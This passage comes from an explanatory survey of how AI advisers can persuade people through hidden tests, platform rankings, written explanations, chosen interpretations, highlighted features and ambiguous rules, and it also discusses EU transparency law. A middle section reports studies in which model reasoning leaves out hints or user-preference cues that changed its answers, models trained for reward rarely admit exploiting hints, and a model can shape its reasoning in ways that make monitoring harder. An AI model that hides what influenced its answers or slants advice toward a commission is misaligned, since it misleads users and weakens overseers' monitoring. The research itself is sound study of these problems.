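Uncertainty between two possible capacities isn't always enough to lower the adviser's payoff. In another example with a non-credible belief, Dai and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the adviser still gets its full commitment payoff. When many capacities are all reasonably likely, however, the adviser can't get that much. An adviser with one more test than another can copy the other's behaviour, then use the extra test to check the state and show the result only when that helps. If the copied behaviour often leaves the human at a non-credible belief, the extra test raises the adviser's payoff by at least some fixed amount. Because the payoff is bounded,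 it can't keep rising this way over a long series of capacities. If the human is instead nearly certain of the capacity, the adviser gets close to its commitment payoff in some equilibrium.

This problem does not arise for the prosecutor or the adviser in the running example. Their best public rule produces beliefs of 0 and 0.5. Both are credible, because at 0.5 the human already acts, so proving the good state would gain nothing, and at 0 the state is known to be bad, so no such proof exists. In one equilibrium the adviser runs the 3/7 test in public and discloses nothing further, and the human acts 60 percent of the time. The leader's best report in the central bank example would fail. After a "bad" report, the firm holds a belief of 1/4 and makes a small investment, but proof of a good economy would lead it to make a large one.

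### Evidence the human did not expect

The two models appear to conflict over the three-action example. Under Arieli and Stewart's theorem, the adviser gets its full 1.8 in some equilibrium, even when the human doesn't know how many tests it has. Dai and colleagues show that it can fall short in every equilibrium. Unlike Dai and colleagues' model, Arieli and Stewart's has no public test, lets the adviser's preferences vary with the state in many cases, and makes the adviser choose all its tests at once. The most important difference is what the human may believe when the adviser shows her something she thought it would never show.

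Bayes' rule does not determine her belief there, because the event had probability zero under her conjecture. Arieli and Stewart's main result allows her to hold any belief. In the three-action example, she could see conclusive proof that the state is good, still think it might be bad, and buy only the basic plan. The adviser then has no reason to look for proof. Dai and colleagues rule this out by requiring her to give no probability to any state that the evidence excludes. They also imply that, if she sees as many results as the adviser could have produced, she takes them at face value.

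Arieli and Stewart also examine a version in which the human must accept what the evidence rules out. Their result still holds if, for every set of states the evidence might leave open, she has a reasonable response that is no better for the adviser than what it would have got under the original plan. For an adviser that wants the same thing in every state, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' requirement that the beliefs be credible. The two papers therefore agree about the running example, and they disagree about the three-action example only because they differ on whether the human may disbelieve proof.

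It is hard to justify disbelieving conclusive proof. But Arieli and Stewart note that the extra requirement matters only because the adviser can design tests that rule out a state entirely. Much of what an AI adviser can show, such as a forecast or a summary of past cases, leaves every state possible. A human could reasonably suspect that the adviser had also found strong evidence on the other side, though less so if she knew that the adviser had time for only one or two analyses.

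### How suspicious the human should be

Dai and colleagues show that the adviser's payoff in their model always lies between what it would get by telling the full truth and what it would get with commitment. In the running example, this means the human acts between 30 and 60 percent of the time. The figure can't fall below 30 percent because the adviser can always choose a public test that reveals the state.

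If there is no upper limit on the number of tests the adviser might have, the 30 percent outcome is also an equilibrium. However many results the adviser shows, the human suspects that it has hidden one more that proved the state bad, so only proof can persuade her. The adviser therefore reveals the state at once, and she gains 0.3 on average, compared with 0 in the equilibrium the adviser prefers. Dai and colleagues show in the January 2026 version of their paper that their conclusions about average payoffs also hold if the adviser learns how many tests it has before choosing the public one.

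If a developer published the exact number of analyses its adviser can run, there would be no grounds for this suspicion. In the running example, the adviser would then get its 60 percent in every equilibrium, and the human would lose any chance of the 0.3. When the number stays hidden, the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the two sides will reach. Dai and colleagues find that a small cost for running or disclosing each test doesn't rule out either the adviser's best outcome or its worst.

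## A shopping platform with a hidden ranking algorithm

A shopping platform decides which product a consumer sees first, so it can influence both what she believes and how much effort she needs to reach each option. An adviser that hides an unfavourable analysis changes only her beliefs. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) study who gains when such a platform has to reveal its ranking rule. The platform never loses from this, just as an adviser never loses by publishing a rule it had hidden. The consumer may gain or lose, depending on her prior.

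### One placement, two effects

The platform sells two products and earns a higher commission on one of them. The consumer already knows the ordinary product, which is worth θ to her. The higher-commission product is new to her, and is worth 1 if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't. The platform can tell from its data whether the new product suits her, but she has only a prior belief.

Before the shopper arrives, the platform fixes a probability for each state that it will show the profitable product first. She looks at the first product and either buys it or pays a search cost to see the other, after which she can buy either. When she looks at the profitable product, there is a probability r that its reviews and description reveal whether it suits her. Otherwise, she learns nothing from them.

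A share h of consumers are *captives*, whose search cost is so high that they buy whatever comes first. The rest are *searchers*, whose search cost c is modest. The platform can't tell them apart.

Placement therefore steers the consumer, since moving past the first product takes her some effort. It may also inform her, if which product the platform shows first depends on what suits her.

Suppose θ is 0.5, c is 0.1, r is 0.3 and h is 0.2, which satisfies the paper's conditions. Compared with the ordinary product, the profitable one then gains her 0.5 if it suits her and loses her 0.5 if it doesn't. This is the running example with the stakes halved and "act" replaced by "buy the profitable product". The prior can again be 0.3.

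If a searcher meets the profitable product first and the reviews don't settle the matter, she buys it when she thinks the chance that it suits her is at least θ − c = 0.4. The cutoff is below 0.5 because switching would cost her 0.1. If she meets the ordinary product first, she looks further only when that chance is at least

[θ(1 − r) + c] ÷ (1 − rθ) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53

### When the ranking is hidden

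At a prior of 0.3, a platform with a hidden ranking always puts the profitable product first, so the consumer learns nothing from its position. Captives buy the product, while searchers buy it only if the reviews prove that it suits them. As a result, it sells in 27 percent of cases.

First place can't be good news here, because the platform would then secretly give it to the profitable product every time.

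At priors above 0.4, there are other equilibria in which consumers distrust the profitable product when it comes first. Their distrust offsets the advantage of its position, so the platform is willing to show either product first. At priors above 0.53, distrust can lead the platform to always put the ordinary product first. With a prior of 0.6, the profitable product sells in 90 percent of cases if it always comes first, but in only 70 percent in either kind of equilibrium with distrust. Consumers can lose too. If the ordinary product always comes first, a captive's average payoff is 0.50 instead of 0.60, and a searcher's is 0.56 instead of 0.65 (own arithmetic).

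The platform would therefore like consumers to infer nothing from the order of products. Boleslavsky and colleagues point out that a norm against using personal data to rank products would achieve this, even if nobody enforced it. Consumers who believed the platform followed the norm would draw no conclusions from a product's position, and the platform could follow it by showing everyone the profitable product first.

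### When the consumer understands the ranking

With a public ranking rule, the platform can use placement to persuade. At a prior of 0.3, its best rule is to show the profitable product first whenever it suits the consumer, and in 9/14 of the cases where it doesn't. Seeing it first raises her belief that it suits her to 0.4, which is just enough for a searcher to buy it unless the reviews prove it unsuitable. If the ordinary product comes first, she knows it is the better match and buys it at once. The paper's term for this rule is *positive sorting*.

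The profitable product now sells in 64 percent of cases. The running example's limit of 60 percent doesn't apply here, because in that example the human lost nothing by declining.

Both kinds of consumer gain in the 25 percent of cases where the ordinary product comes first. A captive gets a product worth 0.5 instead of one worth nothing to her, which adds 0.125 to her average payoff. A searcher would have found the ordinary product anyway, so she saves only the search cost of 0.1, and her average rises by 0.025. An honest ranking, with the better match always first, would give both kinds an average of 0.65, compared with 0.425 for captives and 0.479 for searchers under the platform's rule.

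At a prior of 0.1, positive sorting would be a poor choice for the platform because it could put the profitable product first only a quarter of the time. The platform does better with *negative sorting*, which shows the ordinary product first whenever the profitable one suits the consumer, and in about a tenth of the other cases. When the ordinary product comes first, her belief that the profitable one suits her rises to 0.53, and a searcher pays to look at it. When the profitable product comes first, she knows that it doesn't suit her. A searcher then pays to leave it, but a captive still buys it.

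Captives are worse off under this rule. When they see the ordinary product first, they buy it for a payoff of 0.5, although the other product is now worth 0.53 to them on average. Searchers always incur the search cost, but they also learn something from the order, and with these numbers their net gain is less than 0.001. If the reviews were more informative, with r at 0.35, searchers would lose slightly because they would need the information from the order less.

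Boleslavsky and colleagues prove in general that a transparent ranking makes the platform and both kinds of consumer better off at moderate priors (between 0.16 and 0.4 in this example), while at lower priors it hurts captives and may help or hurt searchers. The paper's closing discussion swaps these two ranges, but its proof matches the figures here. At priors of 0.4 or higher, the platform always puts the profitable product first, as it does in the equilibrium it prefers with a hidden ranking.

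The harm at low priors arises because the platform faces both captives and searchers and cannot tell them apart. If it could, it would always show captives the profitable product first, as it does when the ranking is hidden, and would use positive sorting for searchers, which helps them.

A transparent platform may also benefit from a decoy. Suppose it stocks a third product that is slightly worse for the consumer than the ordinary one and pays a slightly lower commission. At low priors, the platform ranks this product first instead of the ordinary one, because a searcher who sees it needs less encouragement to keep looking.

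### When the platform also gives advice

The platform could also send a recommendation separate from the order of the products. If the consumer doesn't know the rule behind it, the recommendation is cheap talk and has no real effect. If she does know the rule, the platform persuades only through the recommendation and shows everyone the profitable product first.

At a prior of 0.3, the platform recommends the profitable product exactly when it would otherwise have ranked that product first. The consumer receives the same information as under positive sorting, but when she learns that the ordinary product is the better match, it is never the one shown first. Reaching it takes 0.1 off a searcher's payoff, and a captive can't reach it at all. Both get the same payoffs as when the ranking was hidden.

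| Prior | What the consumer understands | How often the profitable product sells | Captive's payoff | Searcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Neither rule | 27% | 0.300 | 0.454 |
| 0.3 | The ranking | 64% | 0.425 | 0.479 |
| 0.3 | The ranking and the recommendations | 69% | 0.300 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | Neither rule | 22% | 0.100 | 0.418 |
| 0.1 | The ranking | 29% | 0.094 | 0.419 |
| 0.1 | The ranking and the recommendations | 36% | 0.100 | 0.418 |

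*Own arithmetic from the formulas in Boleslavsky and colleagues.*

In this example, the gains consumers lose at the moderate prior are much larger than the harm captives avoid at the low prior. Other parameter values would change the sizes of these effects, but not whether captives gain or lose.

Boleslavsky and colleagues suggest a rule of *recommendation-display consistency*, under which a platform that recommends a product must also make it easy to inspect and buy. The platform could then inform consumers only through the order of the products, and consumers with moderate priors would keep their gain. The rule would apply directly to an AI shopping assistant that writes a paragraph of advice above a list of links, because the assistant controls both the recommendation and the display.

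### When a blurred view helps the receiver

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives an example in which the receiver herself wants less transparency. The receiver is an executive who must decide whether to close a branch, which is viable with probability 2/3. Her payoff is 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The branch manager knows whether the branch is viable and decides whether to buy new equipment. He prefers to buy it only if the branch is viable, but he cares more about keeping the branch open.

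The executive learns nothing from seeing the manager's decision. If she kept a branch open only when its manager bought the equipment, the manager of a failing branch would buy it too. She ends up keeping every branch open and is right two times in three.

Suppose instead that the executive hears only from a middle manager, who reports "fine" after every purchase. If there was no purchase, he reports "fine" or "bad" with equal probability. The manager of a failing branch gets 2 from buying equipment he doesn't need, because the branch is then certain to stay open. If he doesn't buy, he gets 3 when the report is "fine" and 1 when it is "bad", which also averages 2, so he is willing to make the honest choice and not buy. The executive closes half the failing branches and no viable ones, so she is right five times in six.

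Whitmeyer proves that when the receiver has two actions and cares about the sender's behaviour only for the information in it, she does as well with the best blur as she would if she could commit to her responses in advance. This can fail with three actions, because she might want to promise a response that she would no longer choose once the report arrived.

The firm in the central bank example also gained from a less reliable report, but neither result justifies hiding a platform's ranking. The executive chooses the less reliable report for her own benefit, and she knows the middle manager's rule exactly. The branch manager behaves differently because he knows the rule too. A platform that hides its ranking chooses what to hide for its own benefit, and the consumer has to guess the rule.

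Blurring also works only if the sender has its own reason to prefer the honest choice. The adviser in the running example has none, so no blurring would make its messages useful to the human.

### What this implies for rules about ranking

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, those parameters must include the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees. Article 27 doesn't distinguish between systems that rank products and systems that give advice. In the model, a disclosure duty that covers both leaves consumers with moderate priors no better off than a hidden ranking would.

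The duty also requires much less disclosure than the model assumes. A consumer who is told that the ranking considers price, ratings and past purchases still can't work out what first place means, and Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that platforms need not disclose every parameter. In shopping experiments with 2,012 participants, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that disclosures modelled on current e-commerce standards did not appear to be enough to make an AI system's persuasion legible. If consumers don't understand a published ranking, the results for a hidden one still apply.

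Some AI assistants may fall outside the article. According to Freshfields, the duty to explain recommender systems in terms and conditions doesn't apply to search engines. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Search engines must describe their main ranking parameters under the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. But Pinsent Masons says that regulation's ranking rules protect only business users, and the proposal summarised in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* would repeal the regulation.

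The Digital Services Act also gives users of some large platforms a right to recommendations that don't rely on profiling. HuffPost Greece's *Η ΕΕ ερευνά τη Shein για εθιστικό σχεδιασμό και πώληση προϊόντων* reports that the Commission's 2026 investigation of the retailer Shein covers this duty. Such an option may protect privacy, but in the model the consumer learns nothing about fit from a ranking that ignores personal data, and the platform would rank its most profitable product first.

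Another kind of transparency makes recommendations easier to check, for example through review aggregators. Gao and Ma (2026), in *Recommendations with Costly Verification*, show that this can backfire when the recommender is bound to a public rule. Suppose that for half the people in the running example, checking the state before acting reduces their payoff by 0.4, and the other half would never find checking worthwhile. The adviser's best rule wrongly recommends action in 20 cases out of 100, because any more would lead the first half to check. If checking reduces their payoff by only 0.3, the adviser would have to cut its wrong recommendations to about 13 to deter them. It does better to let them check and make 30 wrong recommendations, the most that the other half will accept. The average payoff across everyone falls from 0.10 to 0.06 (own arithmetic). Gao and Ma find that when the recommender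 is not bound to a public rule, making checking easier never increases false recommendations.

The ranking model also makes several simplifying assumptions. The platform keeps to its published ranking and knows for certain what suits the consumer, who visits only once and so can't learn from earlier purchases. Her response to a display depends only on cost and evidence, whereas *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) warns that an assistant can rank the best option correctly and still cause a harmful switch by the choice of alternative displayed beside it.

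Prices are fixed as well. Boleslavsky and colleagues let sellers compete by offering commissions, and find that transparency then raises the platform's profit whenever the prior lies outside a middle range, here 0.40 to 0.53. If sellers passed higher commissions on to consumers, higher prices could cancel some or all of the 0.125 that captives gain in the example.

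## An adviser that writes its own explanation

An AI shopping assistant that ranks one laptop first can also write a paragraph explaining why. The human can't see how the assistant chose the words in that explanation, even though it seems to describe plainly how the assistant reached this recommendation, which a published ranking rule often doesn't do.

### Reasons as messages

Suppose the adviser in the running example says "act" and adds a paragraph about the proposal's strengths. A human using Bayes' rule treats the recommendation and the paragraph as one message. If nothing makes the paragraph depend on the facts, that message is cheap talk, and she should ignore it as she would "act" alone.

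Reasons can be more useful than this if she can check them. A sales figure that she can look up is evidence no matter who quotes it, though the adviser may have left out a less flattering one. Reasons can also be more useful if writing them is part of how the adviser reaches its recommendation. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this text *faithful* if the prompt influences the answer only through the written reasoning, and unfaithful if the prompt can also influence the answer without going through it.

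The human would learn less from even a faithful explanation than from a public reporting rule. The explanation describes one decision. To apply Bayes' formula, the human also needs the probability that the adviser would have written the same thing in the other state. "I recommend this because sales rose" may be accurate, but it is weak evidence if the adviser would have found another reason to recommend action had sales fallen.

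### What displayed reasoning leaves out

Researchers look for shortcuts by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which used six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation is not evidence that the model is being candid. In a further experiment, models learned through training to exploit hints for reward, and they disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

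Those models are now old, but Young has put the same types of hint to 12 newer and older models with public weights, using 498 questions. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because three methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

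In the running example, rates like these can determine whether the human follows the advice. Suppose the adviser says "act" on the merits in the good state and to earn a commission in the bad state. In the bad state, the displayed reasoning mentions the commission with probability a. If the reasoning doesn't mention a commission, the human's belief is the same as after "act" from an adviser with alignment probability a, so she again follows the recommendation only if a is at least 4/7.

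| Chance that the reasoning mentions the commission | Belief when it doesn't mention one | How often she acts | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.39 | 0.41 | 0% | 0 |
| 4/7 | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 37% | +0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | +0.30 |

*Own arithmetic. The rates 0.25, 0.39 and 0.90 are borrowed from the hint experiments for illustration.*

At the rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the human should ignore even an explanation that contains nothing suspicious. At the highest rate in Young's experiment, displayed reasoning would be worth nearly as much to her as knowing the truth. If she believes the rate is 0.9 when it is actually 0.25, she acts 82.5 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.225 per decision.

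A hint in an exam question differs from a commission because no developer had an interest in hiding the hint. A developer that rewards its model for getting users to act would also reward it for leaving out the commission, and the value of a would then drift towards zero.

Researchers may also score text that users don't see. In a keyword analysis, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they recognise. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

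*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without hints planted in the questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not perfectly so.

In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of an adviser that looks things up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, they gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue to what the user would like to hear. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's leanings or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. The researchers measured how often the reasoning behind answers that took the user's side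 recorded a decision to tailor them.

On all 15 models, this happened less often when the model had to infer the preference, and less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. That gap between the tool and the user's message ranged from 8 percentage points on GLM 5.2 to 77 on OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

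Some of the silent cases may be coincidences. Answers matched the user's preference between 43 and 58 percent of the time, and every scenario appeared with each side as the user's preference, so a model that ignored the cue could match it about half the time by chance. The reasoning might also mention cues from tools less often because those cues influence answers less. Still, an assistant would probably learn about commissions from a product database rather than from the customer, and on this evidence its reasoning would be less likely to mention them.

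### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and tries to work out what Astra did or what influenced its answer. For most lengths of reasoning, this was harder with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning, which often omits or weakens the relevant evidence and is sometimes empty.

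In two of the tests, the difference remained even when Astra's reasoning was long. In one of these, which used health queries, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which made the influence hard to detect. Yet Astra's final answers in the same test cited the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the text a user reads had become more informative.

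Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over the form and content of its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments), Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent. As a model gains control over its reasoning, that reasoning becomes more like a message the model chooses.

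The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra needs written reasoning less than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Without it, Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, much of its computation has to appear in the text. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that kind of reasoning in unrelated text. But recommending a laptop may not require any written steps, in which case the explanation can be written for the reader rather than to work out the recommendation.

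None of this shows that Astra misleads the people it advises. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its most worrying findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. It also concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about its looped architecture, which other companies might extend until no reasoning step appears in text.

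### Persuading by interpretation

An adviser can also persuade without supplying new facts, by interpreting facts the human already has. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study such an adviser in *Using Models to Persuade*. Everyone sees the same data. The adviser proposes an interpretation, which specifies how likely those data were in each state of the world. The human adopts it if, given her prior, it gives the data at least as high a probability as her *default* interpretation, the one she would otherwise use.

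In the running example, an interpretation gives the data a total probability of

P(data) = 0.3 × P(data given good) + 0.7 × P(data given bad)

and a human who adopts it arrives at the posterior

0.3 × P(data given good) ÷ P(data)

The adviser wants this to be as high as possible. It can claim that the data always occur in the good state, which sets P(data given good) to 1, but no higher. It would also like P(data) to be small, but P(data) must be at least the probability that the default gave, or she will reject the interpretation. Her posterior therefore can't exceed

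prior ÷ probability of the data under the default

If the default gave the data a probability of 0.4, the adviser can raise her belief from 0.3 to 0.75 by claiming that such data always occur in the good state and occur one time in seven in the bad state. This explanation also gives the data a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.4. If the default gave them 0.3 or less, the adviser can make her certain that the state is good. She needs a belief of 0.5 to act, so persuasion works whenever the default gave the data a probability of 0.6 or less.

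The limit reflects a trade-off between how well an interpretation fits the data and how far it can move her belief. An interpretation that makes the data look unsurprising can't move her belief far, because unsurprising data carry little information. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's 2019 working paper illustrates this with a broker who wants a client to buy an actively managed fund. The client thinks that one fund in five is good, and that good funds have a high return in 75 percent of years and bad ones in 25 percent. This fund had a high return last year, which had a 35 percent chance under his default interpretation. On his own, he would conclude that the fund has a 43 percent chance of being good, and he would not invest. The broker can raise that to 57 percent, which is enough for him to invest. But if the broker claims that a high return proves the fund is good, the client doesn't believe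 it, because last year's return would then have had only a 20 percent chance, less than under his default.

More data can give the adviser more room to mislead, because any particular long record is improbable in advance, even under the correct interpretation. Data reliably restrain the adviser only when they leave no room for interpretation. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur has had two failures followed by three successes. An investor who assumes a constant chance of success correctly estimates a 57 percent chance for the next venture. The adviser says that something changed after the second failure and that only the last three ventures count, which raises the estimate to 80 percent. The investor accepts this because the record has a probability of 8.3 percent under the false interpretation, compared with 1.7 percent under the correct one. If the investor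 were willing to consider any interpretation, the estimate could reach 99 percent.

### Why beliefs no longer average to the prior

With a public reporting rule, Bayes plausibility keeps the human's average belief at 0.3. This constraint doesn't protect her from an adviser that chooses its interpretation after seeing the data. Suppose last quarter's sales rose with probability 0.4 and fell with probability 0.6, whether or not the proposal is good. Her default interpretation is correct, so without the adviser she would ignore the sales figures and decline the proposal.

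| What happened | Probability under the default | The adviser's claim | Her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose | 0.4 | A rise always occurs in the good state and in 1/7 of bad cases | 0.75 |
| Sales fell | 0.6 | A fall always occurs in the good state and in 3/7 of bad cases | 0.50 |

*Own arithmetic from the limit in Schwartzstein and Sunderam.*

Her belief averages 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, twice her prior. She acts every time and loses 0.4 per decision, as much as she would lose by blindly trusting an adviser that always says "act".

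Each interpretation, taken by itself, satisfies Bayes plausibility. Under the first, the good news from a rise in sales is balanced by the possibility of a fall, which would prove the state bad. But when sales do fall, the adviser offers the second interpretation instead, so she never receives the bad news. The two interpretations contradict each other, but she hears only one, because the adviser hides the one it would have offered if the figures had been different.

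Binding the adviser to one interpretation before the figures come out would help. Its best choice would be the second interpretation, which would lead her to act only when sales fell, or 60 percent of the time. She would still lose 0.24 on average, because the figures are uninformative. Aina studies a persuader who must speak before knowing what the receiver will observe but can offer several interpretations. An adviser with that freedom could announce both interpretations in the table in advance. If she settled ties in its favour, she would again act every time.

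A human who understood the adviser's motive would see that it can give a flattering interpretation of any data, so she would give the interpretation no weight and decline. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't reason this way, and cite evidence that people don't allow enough for a persuader's incentives. Their main results still hold, at least qualitatively, when receivers are more sceptical of biased persuaders.

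Scepticism can deprive her of useful information if she can't read the data without help. Suppose the first row of the table is true, so a rise in sales really is good news, but she has no idea what sales figures mean. An honest explanation would lead her to act 40 percent of the time and gain 0.2 on average. An adviser that wants her to act would give her the honest explanation after a rise and a false one after a fall, and she would lose 0.4 on average. In an *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into the effects of information and framing. Here the information is worth +0.2 to her and the framing lowers her payoff by 0.6. With other numbers the sum could be positive, and a patient who can't interpret a test result may well be better off with a biased doctor's reading than with none.

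A second adviser won't necessarily bring her closer to the truth. When several persuaders compete, she adopts the interpretation that fits the data best. That is one in which the data were bound to happen, so she learns nothing from them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that with two or more persuaders, and a receiver open to any interpretation, there is always an equilibrium in which she keeps her prior. That would stop the human in the table from acting on noise, but also from learning from informative figures.

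They also find that a persuader does better by tailoring a private message to each listener than by sending everyone the same one, because people differ in their priors and defaults. A chat assistant talks to each user alone, and the conversation often reveals what that user already believes.

### Choosing which true facts to show

One response is to have the adviser select information for the person instead of writing an explanation. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that sees every feature of a case, such as a job application, and shows a few of them to a person, who then decides. Unlike a language model writing a summary, the algorithm can't misstate a feature, so what the person reads is correct even if nobody can vouch for how the algorithm works.

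How she should interpret the features depends on why the algorithm picked them. A *naive* reader considers only the values shown and fills in the rest from her prior. A *sophisticated* reader knows the selection rule and also learns from the choice of features, so under any given rule she does at least as well as the naive reader.

An example adapted from Guo and Spiess shows that the difference can be large. A case has two features. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm may show only one feature, and the reader's loss is the sum of her squared errors in estimating both. Suppose it shows the first feature when the two add up to an odd number and the second when the sum is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first feature is 1 knows that the second must be 0, since 1 + 9 is even. She always works out both features,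 so her loss is zero. A naive reader shown the first feature guesses 4.5 for the second, and her average loss across all four cases is 10.25. If the algorithm had always shown her the second feature, her average loss would have been 0.25 (my calculation from their formula).

A selection rule designed for readers who understand it can therefore be useless or harmful to those who don't. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, partly because the best rule for sophisticated ones is too hard to compute in general, even when the algorithm shows a single feature. When a naive reader has to estimate independent yes-or-no features, the best rule is to show her the most surprising ones. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with a fixed selection. It also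 did better than showing all 43 features other than the price, because the algorithm could leave out facts that would have misled the reader about that home.

All these results assume that the algorithm's designer wants what the human wants. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a misaligned designer could still deceive by failing to highlight what matters most. Suppose the proposal in the running example has five features, each independently favourable with probability 3/4 in the good state and 1/4 in the bad one. The adviser shows one favourable feature whenever there is one. A naive human's belief that the proposal is good then rises to 0.56, so she acts 83 percent of the time and loses 0.23 per decision on average. A sophisticated human knows that even a bad proposal has at least one favourable feature 76 percent of the time, so her belief rises only to 0.36 and she declines (own arithmetic).

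## An adviser that leaves its rule deliberately ambiguous

An adviser can also publish several reporting rules without saying which one it is using. The human knows all the rules but not how likely each one is to be in use. Economists call this *ambiguity*, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are known. Most people dislike ambiguity and would rather bet on a fair coin than on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn when they don't know the mix of colours inside.

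Bose and Renou (2014), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, proposed creating ambiguity on purpose to exploit people's dislike of it. Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018), in *Ambiguous Persuasion*, apply this idea to an adviser. Their adviser gives a set of rules to a third party, who picks one by drawing from an urn whose contents neither the adviser nor the human knows. The adviser is bound by the rule drawn, so it can't switch rules after learning the state.

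### Judging each action by its worst case

When the human in this model receives a message, she applies Bayes' rule separately under each reporting rule on the list, which gives her a set of posteriors instead of one. She then calculates each action's expected payoff at every posterior and picks the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest, which is called *maxmin* choice. Someone unsure of an adviser's motives might adopt similar caution to protect herself, but here the adviser creates the doubt and knows how she will respond to it.

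We can see the effect by changing the payoffs in the running example so that the human earns 1 for a correct choice (acting in the good state or declining in the bad one) and 0 for a mistake. If she believes the state is good with probability p, she expects to earn p from acting and 1 − p from declining. When she knows the adviser's rule, she still acts if p is at least 0.5, so a transparent adviser can still get her to act 60 percent of the time.

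Suppose the adviser announces two rules, each with the messages 1 and 2.

| | Chance of message 1 in the good state | Chance of message 1 in the bad state | Belief after message 1 | Belief after message 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 20/27 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rule B | 7/27 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

*Own arithmetic.*

Both rules satisfy Bayes plausibility. Under rule A, message 1 arrives in 2/9 of cases, so the average posterior is 2/9 × 1 + 7/9 × 0.1 = 0.3, which equals the prior. Rule B is the same rule with the messages swapped, so its average is the same.

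After message 1, the human's probability that the state is good is 1 if rule A applies and 0.1 if rule B does. She acts, because acting earns at least 0.1 under either rule, while declining could earn 0 if rule A applies. Message 2 swaps the probabilities for the two rules, so she acts whichever message the adviser sends.

She is right in only 30 percent of cases, but would have been right in 70 percent if she had ignored the adviser and declined. Both rules are very informative, and she would be right 92 percent of the time if she knew which one applied.

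### Why the payoffs matter so much

With the original payoffs of +1, −1 and 0, the same two rules fail to persuade the human to act after either message, because acting at a belief of 0.1 loses 0.8 on average and declining earns 0 for certain. No other set of rules would raise her chance of acting above the usual limit of 60 percent, because she acts only after a message that leaves her belief at 0.5 or above under every rule in the set.

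A Bayesian would treat the two sets of payoffs alike, because acting beats declining by 2p − 1 in both. The maxmin human treats them differently, because declining has a bad worst case only if she counts a missed opportunity as a failure. If she counts it as nothing, declining is safe, and ambiguity makes her more likely to choose it.

Beauchêne and colleagues prove more generally that if the adviser's favourite action also has the best worst case for the human, some set of rules gets her to choose it every time. In their example, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug, which always works, instead of a cheaper generic that may not. The company sponsors a test of the generic and reports the data, but stays vague about how the data were generated. Whatever the data show, the physician can read them as proof that the generic is ineffective, so she prescribes the brand-name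 drug.

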